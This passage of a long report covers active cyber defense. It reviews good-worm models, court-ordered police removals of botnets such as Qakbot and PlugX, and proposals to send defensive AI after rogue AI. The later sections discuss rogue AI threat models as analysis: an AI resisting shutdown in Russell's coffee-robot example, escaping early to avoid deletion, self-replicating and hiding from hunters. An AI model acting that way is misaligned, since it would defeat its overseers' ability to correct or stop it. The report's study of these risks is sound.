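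Teixeira and colleagues also derived how fast the good worm must spread to stop a botnet from growing. If the bad worm's spreading rate and the other three rates are all 1, the good worm has to spread six times as fast as the bad one. If the good worm never waits for owners, twice as fast is enough. Simulations on random networks of 10,000 devices gave much the same results as the equations. On networks where a few devices have most of the connections, a restrained worm spread more easily but protected fewer devices, because many devices had few neighbours.

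### Machines that change hands

In the simplest model, a machine that the good worm has cleaned stays safe permanently. In *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics* (Xu, Lu and Li, 2016), either side can retake a machine. Secure machines try to clean their compromised neighbours, while compromised machines attack their secure ones. The chance that a machine switches sides depends on how many of its neighbours the other side holds.

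In one version, a compromised machine recovers only if more than a set share of its neighbours are secure. The same network can then end up entirely clean, entirely compromised or divided, depending on its starting state. Holding the most connected machines at the start gives a side a large advantage on a network with a few highly connected machines, but little on a random network, where connections are spread more evenly. If the defender is clearly stronger, it cleans the whole network wherever it starts.

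Xu and colleagues did not try to measure either side's strength in a real network. A defender would have to know these strengths before the release, and with a new worm they would be very hard to determine in time.

### Patches that don't have to break in

A defender can also send patches from servers to machines that have agreed to accept them. In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) studied a system in which dedicated servers warn one another about a worm, filter its traffic and send patches to the machines in their part of the network. They found that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate.

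A simplified calculation shows where the exponential comes from. If each vulnerable machine gets a patch at rate *m*, the vulnerable share falls as *e*⁻ᵐᵗ. A worm that spreads at rate *b* among the remaining machines multiplies its starting number by at most about *e* raised to the power *b*/*m*. If the two rates are equal, the infection grows less than threefold, so from a start of 1% it stays below 3%. It peaks at 17% when the defense is instead a good worm seeded on as many machines as the bad one. If the worm spreads five times as fast as the patching, the limit is about 148-fold, enough to infect every machine from the same 1% start.

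Patching at the worm's rate would be difficult in practice. At Blaster's early speed, the patch would have to reach machines in 13 minutes on average. Vojnovic and Ganesh concluded that automatic patching is feasible if something keeps the worm's scanning rate within reasonable limits. The patch rate needed to contain an outbreak grows only with the logarithm of the number of servers.

*Using Predators to Combat Worms and Viruses* (2004) argues that central patch servers become bottlenecks, and that removing all the bottlenecks would take an impractically large number of servers. But machines can share the work of distributing patches without breaking into one another. Shakkottai and Srikant (2006) considered using peer-to-peer networks for this in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*. Like Kephart's kill signal, such a system can spread a cure exponentially among machines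 that have agreed to take part.

*Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* compares methods that patch vulnerable machines with methods that eliminate or isolate infected ones, all without the owner's knowledge. It proves that the methods can be ranked by how well they fight a worm, and measures their total bandwidth and peak scanning rate. Because of the legal problems, it suggests using them first on networks owned by one company or agency. But the owner of such a network could use patch management instead.

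Toyoizumi and Kara provide the clearest mathematical support for a defense that doesn't spread. In their model, hunters don't need to copy themselves if there are enough of them at the start, though they still break into machines. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that coordinated automatic patching might protect devices about as well as a good worm, but they did not model it.

### What the equations leave out

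Most of these models keep the bad worm's behaviour fixed, but a real attacker can respond. The good worm eventually wins because it can capture the bad worm's machines, and an attacker could give the bad worm the same ability. In the simplest model, the captures would then cancel out, and the ratio between the two worms would stay where it was when the good worm was released, as it does when infected machines are locked. An adaptive AI worm would also not have a constant spreading rate.

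The models also treat cleaning as harmless, although a forced restart or a bad patch can do damage. In the simplest model, the better the good worm performs, the more healthy machines it exposes to that risk. If it starts on 1% of machines, it enters about 68% of the network before the bad worm does, compared with less than 0.1% if it starts on one machine in a million. If cleaning breaks one machine in a thousand, an early release on a network of 10 million breaks about 10,000 machines, most of which were never infected.

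Finally, most of the models treat all machines as equally easy to enter. Suppose instead that the bad worm permanently locks the good worm out of one in ten of the machines it captures. If the good worm is released late, almost every machine catches the bad worm first, so about a tenth of the network remains infected after the good worm has taken the rest. Those copies keep scanning, and they can infect any vulnerable machine that joins the network after the good worm expires.

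## Police removal of malware under court order, 2010–2026

A worm can lock out its rivals by closing the vulnerability it came through, but a botnet's operator has to leave at least one way in to send commands to the infected machines. Since 2010 police have used that channel to clean the machines, or at least cut them off from their operators, without releasing a program that spreads.

### Warnings and stop commands

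In October 2010 Dutch police seized 143 servers behind Bredolab, a botnet that criminals rented out to distribute malware. They used the botnet to send infected computers a program that warned owners and explained how to remove the infection. The police left the removal to the owners, but they had still run their own software on computers in other countries, and lawyers questioned their authority to do so.

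In April 2011 the US government moved to disable Coreflood, malware that recorded keystrokes to steal bank passwords and had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. Prosecutors filed a civil suit against 13 unidentified operators and seized five control servers and 29 domain names. A court order then let the government run substitute servers. Whenever an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute server for instructions, the server sent Coreflood a command to stop running. The Department of Justice described the operation as the first of its kind in the United States.

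Coreflood started again each time an infected computer restarted, so the government had to keep a server running to stop it again. But its operators could no longer send out new versions, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up. Barry Greene, whose organization hosted the substitute servers, told the security news site Krebs on Security that officials were wary of removing the program: "They didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit."

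Within ten days, daily contacts from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the US and by more than 75% abroad, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The servers sent no stop commands to computers abroad, so those commands probably explain little of the decline. The government credited updated antivirus software and the notices sent to owners. Daily contacts are a rough measure of infections, because a computer that restarts several times a day makes several contacts.

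The stop commands helped more clearly in a hospital network where Coreflood had infected about 2,000 of 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could investigate and repair the damage instead of rushing to stop the loss of data.

To remove Coreflood, the FBI asked for written consent from victims it could identify, such as hospitals, banks and universities. The government told the court that this consent made a separate authorization unnecessary. According to Krebs on Security (2011), 24 victims agreed, the FBI sent their computers about 19,000 uninstall commands, and none of the victims reported unintended effects. Owners who wanted Coreflood to keep running could opt out of the stop commands.

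Coreflood was an easy target because it did not check who had sent a command. Many newer botnets did, as Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out, so police would need the operators' keys or a flaw in the malware to command them.

### The change to Rule 41

The Coreflood takedown relied on a civil order. Criminal search warrants were harder to use because a federal magistrate judge could generally authorize searches only within one district. In 2013 the Justice Department complained that a large botnet might require simultaneous warrants in all 94 federal districts, which it considered impossible in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) traces how that complaint led to an amendment of Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which took effect in December 2016.

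Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B), one judge can authorize remote searches of computers across the country. The investigation must concern damage to computers that violates the federal hacking law, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts. The judge must sit in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but a court can delay the notice, normally by up to 30 days.

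The rule lets officers search a computer and "seize or copy" data, but does not mention deleting a program. Prosecutors argue that malware is both evidence and a tool of the crime, so deleting it from a victim's computer counts as seizing it. Judges have repeatedly granted warrants on this basis, after hearing only from the government.

Civil liberties groups objected to the amendment before it took effect. They argued that if one judge could authorize large-scale hacking, the government could take every nationwide operation to the judge most likely to approve it. The Intercept (2016) reported this warning in an article about an earlier operation in which the FBI hacked visitors to a child abuse website under a single warrant. By then, 11 courts had upheld the warrant and three had ruled for defendants.

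The Justice Department replied that the amendment changed only which judge could hear an application, and that investigators would still have to show probable cause. That is true, but it does not address the complaint that investigators could choose their judge. The five-district condition does little to limit that choice, because almost any large botnet meets it.

In 2017 the FBI used the new rule against Kelihos, a peer-to-peer botnet whose machines passed orders to one another, so there was no central server to replace. The FBI spread new routing information through the network until infected computers communicated only with a sinkhole, an FBI server that sent them no orders. This cut the computers off from the operator but left the malware on them.

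### Retadup, Emotet and the Exchange servers

In 2019 French police removed the Retadup worm from a large number of computers without releasing another worm. Retadup had spread mainly in Latin America and used infected computers to mine cryptocurrency. The antivirus company Avast found a flaw that would make a copy delete itself if the control server sent a particular reply. The main server was in France, so Avast told the French Gendarmerie, which obtained a prosecutor's approval and replaced the server in July. About 850,000 infected computers, most of them outside France, contacted the replacement and received the reply.

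In January 2021, after an international operation took over Emotet's servers, German federal police sent infected computers a new version of the malware that could contact only police-controlled servers and would uninstall itself on 25 April. The three-month delay gave administrators time to look for other malware that Emotet had brought in, since finding Emotet was often the best clue to its presence. Emotet began spreading again in November 2021 with help from another botnet, TrickBot.

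By April 2021, hackers had broken into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small scripts that let them run commands through a web page. Some owners had not removed the scripts despite widespread warnings. That month, under a warrant from a judge in Texas, the FBI connected to hundreds of US servers through the web shells, copied the scripts as evidence and sent each server a command to delete them. It did not patch the servers or look for other malware.

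A web shell does nothing until someone connects to it, so the FBI had to enter each victim's server. It did so before telling the owners, whereas ten years earlier it had asked Coreflood's victims to sign a form before it removed anything.

Later operations entered victims' machines to different degrees. In 2022 the FBI removed the malware Cyclops Blink from the small number of hacked devices that Russian military intelligence was using to control the rest. This cut thousands of other devices off from Russian control without the FBI entering them. *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* warned that owners still had to fix the vulnerability. In 2023 the FBI asked for permission to connect to computers infected with Snake, a Russian espionage program, and give Snake commands that would permanently disable it. According to a Department of Justice affidavit, FBI staff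 had studied the malware on victims' computers with the owners' consent.

### How the FBI took over Qakbot

Qakbot spread mainly through spam email, and its operators sold other criminals, including ransomware gangs, access to the infected computers. Records on one operator's computer showed fees from about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023. In August 2023 the Department of Justice (2023) applied for a warrant to take over the botnet.

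Each copy of Qakbot carried a list of 10 to 20 "Tier 1" servers and tried to contact them every one to four minutes. These were victims' computers on which the operators had installed an extra module for relaying traffic. They passed encrypted messages through rented Tier 2 servers to a Tier 3 server, where the operators issued commands. The FBI had gained access to the operators' computers and knew the encryption keys.

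The affidavit set out a plan with four steps:

1. The FBI would identify the current Tier 1 computers.
2. Using Qakbot's own commands and keys, it would tell them to replace the relay module with one that the FBI had written. The new module contained a different key, which would lock the operators out.
3. It would tell the Tier 1 computers to send traffic to an FBI server instead of Tier 2.
4. When an infected computer next asked for instructions, the FBI server would tell it to download an uninstaller.

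Some victims' computers would therefore relay the uninstaller to others. But these relays already existed, and cleaned computers did not become new relays, as they would have with a good worm. The FBI could also stop the operation by switching off its server. Healthy computers would not receive the file, because they lacked the server list and keys.

The judge approved the warrant on 21 August. The document, which the US District Court for the Central District of California issued under the title *In the Matter of the Search of Computers Infected with Qakbot Malware* (2023), gave the FBI 14 days to act, at any time of day or night. The FBI could copy Qakbot's encryption keys and server lists, and the internet addresses and routing information that showed whether the operators still controlled a computer. It could not take physical property, copy other content or change how the computers worked,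 except as the affidavit described.

The FBI had tested both files and reviewed their source code to check that they would not affect other software. The uninstaller was meant to disconnect a computer from the botnet so that Qakbot could not install anything else. It did not remove malware that Qakbot had already installed, such as ransomware or password-stealing programs. Owners therefore needed to know what had happened, because their computers could still be infected.

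The judge let the FBI delay notice for 30 days because an early warning could have reached the operators. The FBI server recorded the addresses of computers that contacted it so that the bureau could notify their owners. According to the Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the FBI worked with Microsoft, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that reports infections to network operators, and other organizations to notify them. Investigators also recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials and gave them to two websites where people could check for their own.

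The operation began on 25 August, and the government announced it four days later. The announcement gave a figure of more than 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. This was the number of computers the FBI had identified as actively infected between September 2022 and mid-June 2023, not the number it cleaned. Some had probably been repaired or switched off by the time the operation began. Krebs on Security (2023) put the number cleaned at "tens of thousands".

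The warrant covered only computers in the United States, but according to the affidavit, victims' computers throughout the world would download the file. The Justice Department later confirmed that the servers had also sent the instruction to computers outside the United States. France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia took part in the operation, but they could not give permission on behalf of other countries.

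### Qakbot's return

When the government announced the operation, the Justice Department would not say whether it had arrested anyone. Less than four months later, Microsoft reported a new Qakbot email campaign aimed at the hospitality industry, using a version its researchers had not seen before.

In May 2025 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian they accused of leading the group. They alleged that he and his associates had continued to attack companies after losing the botnet, for example by flooding employees with unwanted email and then tricking them into giving the attackers access.

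The operation still took away computers that Qakbot's operators had spent years infecting, and it seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. But because Qakbot spread mainly by spam, the operators didn't need any surviving copies to start again.

### A worm without an operator

One version of PlugX, a Windows espionage program that the US government linked to hackers working for China, kept spreading after its operators had apparently lost interest. It copied itself onto USB drives and then onto any Windows computer the drive was plugged into. Every copy contacted the same control server address.

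In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, gained control of that address for $7. Over six months, 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it, about 90,000 to 100,000 of them on a typical day. Aime and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, warned that someone else could take over such an abandoned botnet just as cheaply.

PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, but The Record reported that Sekoia's researchers worried about the legal consequences of sending it worldwide. They proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country would decide how to handle infected computers on its territory. French police led the operation that followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that the operation covered ten countries and sent 59,475 removal payloads to 5,539 addresses. That is about 11 per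 address, perhaps because many computers can share an address and some needed cleaning more than once.

In the American part of the operation, the control server, which French police now controlled, first requested each infected computer's IP address. It then sent the delete command only to computers in the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the command made PlugX delete its files and the settings that started it with Windows, create a small script, and stop. The script then deleted the program, its folder and finally itself. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files.

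A computer could receive the command only when it was switched on and contacted the server, so the FBI obtained nine successive 14-day warrants, covering late August 2024 to 3 January 2025. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation removed the malware from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

The operation could not reach many infected computers, including those in countries that had not agreed to take part and those that never went online. An infected USB drive could also bring PlugX back to a clean computer. Sekoia had worked out a payload that could clean a drive and restore its files, but SecurityWeek noted that this worked only if the drive was plugged in at the time. The steps in the FBI's affidavit did not include cleaning drives.

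### Changing settings on routers

A cleaned router can soon be infected again, as Hajime's author found. When the Department of Justice applied for permission to clean hacked routers in 2023, it therefore also asked to take "limited, reversible steps" to prevent reinfection.

In January 2024 the FBI used the criminal malware Moobot to delete malicious files from routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over. It then changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. The Department of Justice described this as a reversible measure to keep the hackers out until owners could secure the devices. Later that year the FBI disrupted a Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices. According to the Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, the hackers tried to prevent the disruption and failed.

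Operation Masquerade, which the government announced in April 2026, mainly changed router settings. Russian military hackers had altered the DNS settings of TP-Link routers. DNS looks up the numerical address for a website's name, so altering the settings let the hackers send selected victims to fake versions of services such as Outlook and steal their passwords. The FBI sent routers in the United States commands that collected evidence, restored legitimate DNS settings and closed the hackers' original way in.

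The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* reports that the government tested the commands on the affected hardware and firmware with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Owners could undo the changes with the reset button or through the router's settings page. This protects them from a bad repair, but a factory reset can also bring back the weakness. The FBI still advised owners to update the firmware and replace routers that their manufacturers no longer supported.

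### Operations in 2026

Police don't always try to clean infected devices. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, including Aisuru and KimWolf, that together had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, cameras and routers. The Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes seizures of domains and virtual servers but no removal command. The operation was meant to cut the operators' communications, so vulnerable devices presumably stayed vulnerable.

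Control servers can also help investigators find the people behind a botnet. *United States v. Jacob Butler* (2026), a criminal complaint filed in May over the KimWolf botnet, describes how an employee of the internet company Lumen noticed a KimWolf control server running briefly on the company's equipment. Investigators then used a search warrant to obtain its source code, attack records and administrators' login records.

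Police used a sinkhole again in late August, against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had operated since 2003. It had over 15,000 endpoints, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*. The security company CrowdStrike ran the sinkhole with US and European authorities. According to the Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, Shadowserver, internet providers and national response teams are to work with victims to clean the computers.

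Two other operations targeted the websites that spread malware. SocGholish broke into WordPress sites and showed visitors a fake browser update. In June, authorities cleaned 14,971 sites and took down 106 servers and domains. Security Point Break (2026) compares the cleaned sites with the more than 1.44 million compromised sites available to SocGholish over the previous three years. They were about 1% of that total, although many of the others may no longer have been infected by June.

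In November police acted against Gootloader, which used fake legal documents on hacked WordPress sites to infect visitors. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports that police cleaned 681 websites and took down 14 servers and 218 domains. The Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) counts over 100 servers cleaned, which is compatible with Otto's figure because one server can host many sites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Cleaning a website protects its future visitors, but people who had already downloaded the malware still had to remove it, and Shadowserver helped notify them.

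### Consent, notice and the risk of damage

The computers the FBI enters usually belong to victims, who generally find out afterwards. The government argues that most victims don't know their computers are infected and that early notice would help the criminals. This argument was strong in the Qakbot case because the operators were active and could have changed the malware or destroyed evidence.

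The case for delaying notice to computer owners was weaker for PlugX. The government asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, more than four months after the first warrant, because publicity might lead the hackers to change the malware. But Sekoia's researchers had publicly discussed removing the malware months before that warrant, so the hackers could already have read about it. French police also controlled the server that the infected computers contacted. Some owners may have waited months to be notified.

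Critics also worry that government code could damage computers. The FBI responds mainly that it tests its commands, uses functions already built into the malware where it can, and makes changes to routers reversible. The 24 Coreflood victims who consented reported no problems, but they knew what the FBI had done. Owners who don't know about a remote command are unlikely to connect it with a later fault, so their lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

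The Qakbot and PlugX warrants allowed the FBI to collect technical information from infected computers, but not their owners' documents or messages. This limit protects privacy only if the judge understands the technical plan and the FBI follows it. Owners cannot challenge the plan beforehand because they don't know about it.

The government has also gone further over time. In 2011 it would not uninstall Coreflood without written consent, but by 2026 it was changing the settings of people's routers without asking them. Each step had a practical reason, and a reversible change to a hacked router may well be better for its owner than leaving the router alone. But Rule 41 still refers only to searching, seizing and copying, and adding a firewall rule is harder to describe as a seizure than removing a malicious file.

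### DARPA's autonomous botnet hunters

In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), a programme to develop software agents that could neutralize botnets without relying on the botnets' own control channels or involving the owners of the infected machines.

The programme had three main parts. The first was a group of tools to find infected networks and identify the devices on them. The second would produce exploits for known vulnerabilities, so that an agent could enter an infected network without disrupting it. Welchia had also entered through security holes. The third was the agents themselves, which would move through the network on their own, find the botnet's software and disable it.

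DARPA considered existing responses too slow for large botnets, and existing active defense too imprecise and unpredictable. Its goals therefore included avoiding false effects, meaning unintended harm to legitimate systems. Researchers were to measure how accurately their tools identified infected networks and devices, and how stable the ways into them were. They also had to show that an agent could disrupt a botnet without affecting the systems and networks around it. This is harder than testing one uninstall command, because an agent that chooses its own route may reach devices its designers never tested.

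DARPA has published little about how well the agents performed, and there is no public account of their use against a live botnet. In the police operations, people wrote the removal commands and decided which machines should receive them. AI has since begun to help with other parts of the work. Schurter (2026), in *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten*, reports that AI helped investigators and Microsoft specialists disable more than 200 malware servers in June 2026.

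## The proposal to send defensive AI after rogue AI, 2019–2026

A rogue AI could change its methods in the middle of a hunt, whereas the botnets DARPA's hunters would have chased changed only when someone rewrote them. Since 2019, several researchers have suggested that a second AI could keep up with a rogue AI, but others think the second AI might be as dangerous as the first.

### The 2019 debate

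In 2019 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate, so people greatly overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long argument that followed on Facebook.

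Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that an AI could be dangerous without any such drive. He described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some probability *p* of switching the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot always succeeds if it presses the button, but succeeds with probability only 1 − *p* if it doesn't. Pressing is therefore the best plan however small *p* is, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

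LeCun answered with a list of safeguards. He wrote that only very foolish engineers would build a powerful machine without protective terms in its objective, or without a way to add more later. He added that any machine depends on hardware that people can attack. His last resort was a second machine, "designed solely to neutralize an evil super-intelligent machine". He argued that it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

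Zador suggested that people could build "protector robots" whose only goal was to stop other robots from killing humans, and arm them at least as well as the coffee robots. Protectors change the calculation in Russell's problem. If a protector has probability *q* of stopping a robot that presses the button, pressing succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, and the robot does better to leave the button alone whenever *q* is larger than *p*. But the robot would then also gain from disabling the protector, if it could.

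Russell complained that Zador had changed the problem instead of answering it. He called the protectors "frankly terrifying, although I suppose the NRA would approve". The NRA, the American gun lobby, argues that armed citizens are the best defense against armed criminals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated much of the exchange, noted that Russell had not explained this objection. Bengio interpreted it to mean that the protectors could leave people worse off, because they would carry weapons and could also be misaligned, with goals their builders did not intend.

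LeCun objected to Bengio's description of the defenders as military robots. He compared them to police, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not over humans. Such a limit would restrict what they target, but it wouldn't protect the people who depend on the computers the target runs on. Welchia attacked only software, yet it stopped consulates from issuing visas. The limit is also part of the defender's objective, so the builders could get it wrong like any other part.

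LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about whether one AI could supervise another. LeCun suggested that if AI became too clever for people to set its objectives, similarly powerful AI could set them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces fakes while another, the discriminator, learns to spot them. Bengio replied that discriminators are often biased, and that training a generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work because the generator settles on a single kind of output that fools it. A defensive AI that stopped learning could fail in much the same way if a rogue AI found a disguise that fooled it.

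Bengio thought the disagreement might be about how much risk each side would accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, but Russell did not, because the remaining 0.1% could mean the end of humanity. LeCun thought the discussion was premature because no AI system of the time acted autonomously. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for one, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". AI agents can now break into test servers and start working copies of themselves, so that objection no longer holds.

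### Do specialists beat generalists?

LeCun had made the same proposal three years earlier, in a Facebook post that he marked as "not being really serious". *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the post but, for that reason, does not respond to the proposal. LeCun explained his reasoning more fully in the post than in the 2019 debate. He argued that a machine with one narrow skill can be far better at it than a general intelligence; for example, a $30 toy can beat most people at chess. He also argued that a rogue AI would have to use some of its resources to take over the world, while the AI hunting it could use all of its resources for the hunt.

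The second argument depends on how the rogue AI divides its computing power. Suppose both sides have the same amount, the rogue AI spends a share *d* of its own on hiding and defending itself, and each unit spent this way takes *k* units of hunting to overcome. The hunter wins if *kd* is less than 1. If the rogue AI spends half its computing power on survival, the hunter can win even when each of those units takes almost two units of hunting to overcome. If it spends a tenth, the hunter can win even when each takes almost ten.

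But the rogue AI chooses *d*. In Russell's example, survival is useful for almost any goal, so an AI under attack has a reason to put everything into surviving and return to its other plans later. The hunter then wins only if hunting takes fewer resources than hiding. The hunt may still be worthwhile, because an AI that spends all its resources on hiding has none left to do harm.

Chess is a poor model for hunting a rogue AI because its rules are fixed and the game ends at checkmate. A hunter has to remove every copy, since a single survivor can restore the population. It must also follow the rogue AI into whatever activity the AI tries next. A specialist in finding malicious files would probably not notice that its target had paid someone to rent a server. It would no longer be a specialist if its builders taught it about payments, persuasion and everything else a rogue AI might try.

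Recent experience with hacking also counts against the claim that specialists always win. The agents that replicated themselves in tests by Air and colleagues were general language models with tools, as was the adaptive worm built by Guan and colleagues. General ability helped because each new machine presented a different problem.

LeCun's argument works better for narrow parts of the job, such as recognising a known file, blocking a stolen password and checking whether a program has permission to run. A small program can do these tasks well, and its builders can test it more thoroughly than a general agent. LeCun also pointed out that a virus can kill a person despite having no intelligence, so a hunter might not need to match its target's general ability if it can exploit a weakness in the target.

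Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, later agreed that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help people counter a rogue one. He worried most about an algorithmic improvement that suddenly put one AI far above all the others. A hunter built on older methods could then lose even with the same number of chips. He also thought that defensive AI would probably have to be safe and aligned itself, and he would not rely on it alone. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he added that nobody yet knew how to make an AI smarter than humans behave as its developers intended. Developers would have to solve that problem before using such an AI as a hunter.

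A defensive AI would have a better chance against a rogue AI that escapes early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers an AI that expects its developers to delete or replace it within months. It may try to escape at the first chance, even a poor one, because waiting means certain defeat. It may also overestimate its chances. The first serious rogue AI could then be no more capable than the systems defenders already have, and quite possibly less capable.

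Success would also be very valuable. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if defenders could stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, it would hardly matter whether the threat came from an accident, a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Even openly published models would no longer threaten humanity's existence. Alignment alone does not provide this protection, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a criminal.

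### Defensive AI as an immune system

The immune-system version of the proposal puts defenders in place before an attack. In August 2025 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), which called for a "digital immune system". Ali Nouri argued that American policy relied too heavily on denying advanced chips to rivals and on the safeguards that AI companies build into their models. He thought neither could keep up with a technology that is so easy to copy and repurpose. He wanted to add a third line of defense, AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and act on departures from it.

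Banks already use such models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use them to catch phishing. Nouri proposed extending the approach to the places where misuse of AI could do the most damage. A model inside a power grid's control system could detect code running silently at a substation before any equipment failed. A model in a DNA synthesis laboratory could compare each order with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it found a match.

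These are resident agents, so they avoid most of the problems that good worms caused, but they still leave machines without them unprotected. A rogue AI on a rented server or a neglected router would not encounter a defender until it tried to enter a protected system. Nouri acknowledged that small utilities, schools and local governments would need public support to adopt the tools.

The defenders would also learn what is normal from past activity, but normal activity keeps changing, which was also a problem for computer immune systems. Because the defenders would run deep inside critical infrastructure and collect sensitive data, an attacker who took one over would gain a great deal. Nouri therefore wanted them to undergo the same adversarial testing and supply-chain checks as any other national security asset.

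In March 2026, commenters on *Personality Self-Replicators* discussed a more aggressive version of the proposal, for use against lightweight agents that copy only their text files. One commenter thought it was good news that anyone can start such an agent, because it meant that adding an immune system against them to the internet shouldn't be hard if it ever needed one.

Another commenter liked the analogy but doubted that the defense would be easy. A defender usually can't read the files that define a hostile agent, so it has to identify the agent by its behaviour, as immune cells identify other cells by their surface markers. Hosting companies and model providers have the necessary data and might look for programs that rent new servers, open accounts automatically, use throwaway email addresses and copy files out. But ordinary software deployment and bot farms that write fake product reviews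 involve some of the same steps. Replicators could also learn to behave like ordinary software.

The essay questioned the analogy with the immune system. Immune cells hold a privileged position in the body, whose other systems recognise and work with them. A defensive replicator on the open internet would have no such position by default. It would have to find servers and money like any other agent, and it would probably lose to rivals that devoted no resources to being useful. It could also mutate in harmful directions, though the essay did not count this as a flaw in the analogy, since leukemia and lymphoma are cancers of the immune system.

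A small difference in growth rate compounds quickly when both sides are multiplying. Suppose a defender puts 20% of its resources into hunting and grows 20% more slowly as a result. By the time the hostile agents have doubled ten times, the defenders have doubled only eight times and fallen behind by a factor of four. After the hostile agents have doubled twenty times, the gap is a factor of 16. This calculation ignores the hostile agents that the defenders remove, so it shows how much the hunting must achieve just to make up for the defenders' slower growth.

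A commenter answered that people could supply the missing privilege by giving the defenders money and computing resources while cutting off the hostile agents. In the example, the defenders would keep pace if people slowed the hostile agents' growth by the same 20%. This argument is fairly strong because companies and governments control most of the servers, models and payment systems that either side would use. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* similarly argues that defensive AI in general may have lawful access to money, staff, communication channels and the cooperation of the authorities, although the law also limits what it may do.

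Cutting off the hostile agents' resources would be harder than supplying the defenders. The essay notes that banks can block a credit card fairly easily, but an agent may use cryptocurrency and move to new tokens faster than anyone can shut down the old ones. A commenter replied that transactions in these tokens are traceable by design and that an agent would have great difficulty laundering its money. But a light agent doesn't need much money, and some hosting companies offer free servers large enough to run one. Hostile agents may also find human sponsors. The essay mentions Automaton, a project whose creator wants to release self-replicating agents deliberately.

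Defenders have little reason to copy themselves if people are paying for them anyway. A company can start as many as it needs on its own servers and stop them when the work is done. The essay says that letting defenders reproduce seems like a bad idea at first glance, and goes on to sketch how they might prove their identity. Funded defenders that don't reproduce avoid the two main risks it raises, because they don't have to compete for servers and have far less opportunity to evolve.

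### Digital vermin

Michael Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) gives the most detailed account of sending AI to fight a rogue AI. Vermeer assumed an extreme emergency in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and the US government. He looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and chose three to examine: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools.

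Vermeer described the tools as narrow models whose agency their builders would remove or restrict. He considered two designs, one to deny computing power to the rogue AI and another to remove it.

The first design is "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto any machine the rogue AI might use and waste the machine's computing power. Vermeer credited the idea to a colleague, Edward Geist, whose original digital vermin were artificial organisms that escaped from simulations into real computers. Vermeer proposed releasing something similar on purpose. He compared it to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until a computer has no capacity left. He also compared it to the malware criminals use to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, except that the vermin would perform useless calculations.

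The vermin would need advanced hacking skills to establish themselves on new systems. They would also have to modify themselves well enough to colonize unfamiliar machines and stay ahead of the rogue AI's countermeasures. Ideally they would have a kill switch, so that people could remove them after the crisis. Vermeer considered the hacking skills realistic, because the rogue AI would presumably have them already. He was much less sure that the vermin could adapt faster than a highly capable opponent.

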